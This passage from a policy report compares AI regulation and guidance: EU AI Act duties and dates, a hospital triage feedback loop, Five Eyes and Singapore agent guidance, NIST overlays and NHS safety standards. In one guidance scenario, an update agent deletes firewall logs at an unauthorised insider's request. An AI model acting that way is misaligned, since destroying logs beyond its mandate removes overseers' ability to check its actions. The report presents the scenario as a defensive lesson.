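- The triage supplier must monitor its product after sale and, where relevant, analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. But it may not know which bed software the hospital uses.
- The hospital knows about both systems. It must monitor the triage system, but Article 26 doesn't expressly require it to test the two together.
- The bed company doesn't supply any part of the triage system, so the rule on written agreements doesn't cover it. It may have no high-risk duties of its own either.

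Article 27 comes closest to closing the gap. Before first use, a public hospital must assess how a system like this could affect people's fundamental rights, including by describing its own processes and the likely risks of harm. A thorough written assessment might reveal the loop, but the article doesn't require a test. The AI Office, the EU body that enforces parts of the Act, must produce a questionnaire template to simplify the task, but a standard form may not include a question about beds.

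The amended definition of a "safety component" has a similar weakness. It covers a component whose purpose is to reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure or malfunction would endanger people or property. Both tests apply to one component at a time, and in the example no component fails.

The hospital would still have some responsibility. If it has reason to think the triage system presents a risk, it must suspend the system and alert the supplier and the authorities. An injured patient might also sue for negligence. But the duty to suspend applies only once someone has noticed the danger, and a lawsuit comes after the injury.

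Supervision is also split between the AI Office, which supervises the model company, and national authorities, which supervise the triage supplier and the hospital. When one company develops both a model and a system based on it, the AI Office usually supervises both, but the amendment makes an exception for medical devices and several other kinds of product. An investigator tracing a wrong score from the model to the waiting area would therefore need help from at least two authorities.

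### When the rules apply

The supplier's and the hospital's duties for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment that postponed them was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and sets the last three dates in this table.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
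| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems that are products, or safety components of products, under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

The triage system could belong in both of the last two rows, because the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use and also covers medical devices. When a system belongs in both, the supplier follows the assessment procedure for medical devices. The amendment has no similar rule for which date applies, so a careful supplier would work to the earlier one.

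A supplier that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This spares suppliers from redoing finished work, but it also gives them a reason to avoid design changes that would make an old system safer. The amendment doesn't specify whether a new version of the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

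The ban on sexual images applies differently to providers and deployers. A provider may not sell a system that is intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly makes them because it lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system to make them. The European Union lists both refusal training and output filters as possible safeguards, so a provider can combine model-level safeguards with interaction controls. A provider whose service is meant to make nude images of consenting people should include a reliable way to collect and prove their consent.

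### Guidance on agents from five countries and Singapore

The AI Act has no separate set of rules for agents. Official guidance goes into much more detail, but deployers can choose whether to follow it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from May 2026, is joint guidance with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It asks organisations that run agents to:

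- use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad access;
- begin with narrow access and widen it in stages;
- check an agent's identity and permissions at every request;
- decide for themselves which actions need human approval, and never leave that decision to the agent;
- stop agents from changing logs, and hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it;
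- assign responsibility for errors.

One of its scenarios shows why several of these are needed together. An agent that installs security updates has permission to change any file on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the update and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow the deletion even though the insider isn't among the staff entitled to order it.

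The agencies also recommend STPA, reasoning that security risks often come from interactions between components. This is strong official support, but not new evidence that STPA works. The guidance makes more than a hundred recommendations without ranking them by importance, so it does not help a small company that can follow only ten decide which to choose. Some recommendations also look weaker than others. For example, the agencies suggest having redundant agents check each other's outputs, but different models often make the same mistakes.

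IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information technology and media, takes a more permissive approach in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It expects that agents will update customer databases and make payments, and asks organisations to limit the tools and systems each agent can reach. It also asks them to divide responsibilities clearly with their suppliers, test agents before use, release them gradually and tell users what the agents can do.

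IMDA accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent in a large deployment. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that approval still works. The current version of its guidance suggests tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. These figures are easy to collect, but a low override rate doesn't show whether reviewers are paying attention, so organisations would still need to plant errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

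The two documents would give the hospital different advice if its triage system were an agent. Under the five-country guidance, it shouldn't use an agent for triage because the task is sensitive and not low-risk, while Singapore's framework would allow it with suitable limits and approvals. Neither document is binding, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations in Singapore remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether or not they follow the framework.

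### What the United States has produced so far

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has a large catalogue of security controls for computer systems. It is now writing *overlays*, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the agency renamed the project in October 2026 after an executive order directed federal bodies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

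The overlays for single agents and groups of agents did not exist in October, when NIST still listed both as "proposed use cases". The only overlay text on the project's page was an outline for *predictive AI*, such as software that forecasts when a machine will fail. In that outline, NIST (2026) placed agents in the last of five planned volumes and expected to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. It had also planned to issue drafts of the first two volumes by the middle of 2026, but neither was on the page in October.

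The outline gives some idea of what an agent overlay might contain. Its entry on least privilege calls for organisations to set the minimum access for models and automated processes as well as for people. Other entries cover separate test environments, analysis of a change's impact and procedures for failing safely. NIST says organisations could use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. The overlays are about security, so even a finished set might not cover the hospital's waiting-area loop, which involves no attack and only genuine data.

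NIST's work on agent identity is also at an early stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper proposing work on how organisations could identify agents and control what they are authorised to do, but the paper doesn't set a standard.

US policy on the most advanced AI has concentrated instead on government access to models before release. As early as August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a NIST institute access to major new models before their public release. This access lets government experts test whether a model gives useful help with hacking or weapons, which a hospital doesn't have the skill or clearance to do. But they can't test how the model will behave alongside a hospital's bed software, because the hospital hasn't connected it to anything yet.

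### England's paired standards for health software

In England, two standards under the Health and Social Care Act 2012 already divide safety duties for health software between the manufacturer and the organisation that deploys it. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to assess and manage the risks its product could pose to patients. DCB0160 requires the deploying organisation to do the same for its own use of the product. Oskrochi and colleagues explain that an organisation in the National Health Service (NHS) must not buy a product without the manufacturer's assurance or put it into use without its own assurance.

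In theory, this covers the link that the AI Act leaves unclear. An English hospital that followed DCB0160 properly would have to consider how its staff use the triage scores and what its other software does with them. The hospital could rely on the manufacturer's assessment instead of examining the product from scratch.

In practice, NHS organisations in England often lack the required documents for the digital tools they use. According to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*, researchers sent freedom of information requests to 239 of these organisations in early 2025, and 178 supplied usable data on 14,747 deployments. More than 10,000 deployments, or about 70%, had no documented assurance. In the median organisation, only 25.6% of tools had full assurance.

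A missing document doesn't prove that a tool is unsafe, and the study covered health software in general, not just AI, and relied on organisations' own reports. Even so, the gap is too large to be mainly the result of poor filing. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues state that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards* announces a review to keep both standards practical and up to date, but clearer standards may change little if nobody checks whether hospitals follow them.

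The workload may matter as much as the lack of enforcement. The 178 organisations averaged 83 deployments each. If one assessment took ten working days, which is a guess, an average organisation would need 830 working days, or nearly four people working full time for a year. A duty that is reasonable for one product can become unmanageable for a hospital with dozens.

### Few developers or many deployers

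That burden is a strong argument for regulating developers. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they employ many of the people who understand them. A regulator with twenty good inspectors could visit all of these companies but only a tiny fraction of the hospitals, shops and schools that use their models. When a developer fixes a fault, every customer who uses the new version benefits.

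The original EU AI Act required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The EU has since amended the Act so that they only have to take measures to support their staff's learning, and no employee has to reach a particular level. The EU decided that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and placed an extra burden on companies, especially small ones.

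But a developer can't control a link it doesn't know about. The model company doesn't know where the hospital's low-priority patients wait, and it couldn't move them if it did. Even a perfect model would not break the loop, because the score would still depend on an old blood pressure reading. Rules for developers also become much less effective when a company publishes a model's weights. Rules for deployers still apply to a hospital that uses such a model, though they won't stop a criminal from misusing it.

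Dividing duties between developers and deployers also leaves out the triage supplier. It may sell the same system to a hundred hospitals, so it can spread the cost of testing, and it knows far more about emergency medicine than the model company does. The AI Act puts most of the high-risk duties on such suppliers, which seems right. Model companies should be responsible for dangers a model poses wherever it is used, such as help with weapons, and for giving suppliers accurate information. Hospitals should be responsible for what only they can know, mainly their staffing and their other software. A shop that uses AI to write product descriptions should have few duties, if any.

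Dividing responsibility creates a danger of its own, because each side may relax in the belief that the other is checking. Suppose a hospital that knows it is the only safeguard finds 90% of dangerous interactions, so it misses 10%. If the supplier shares the duty and each side makes less effort, each might find only 60%. Even if their misses are independent, together they miss

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16%.

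Two superficial checks would then be worse than one careful check. The percentages are invented, but suppliers and hospitals do face the temptation to leave the checking to each other. A supplier can write "the hospital must check connections to other software" in its instructions, while the hospital assumes that an officially approved product needs no further checks.

Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring the supplier and the hospital to sign a single list of the system's links before the hospital starts using the system. Each row would name the person who controls that link and the test they have done. The hospital would have to add the link to the bed software, because only the hospital knows that this software reads the scores. If neither side accepted responsibility for that link, an inspector would see the blank and know where to look. Inspectors could check a sample of hospitals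 this way without understanding every model they use.
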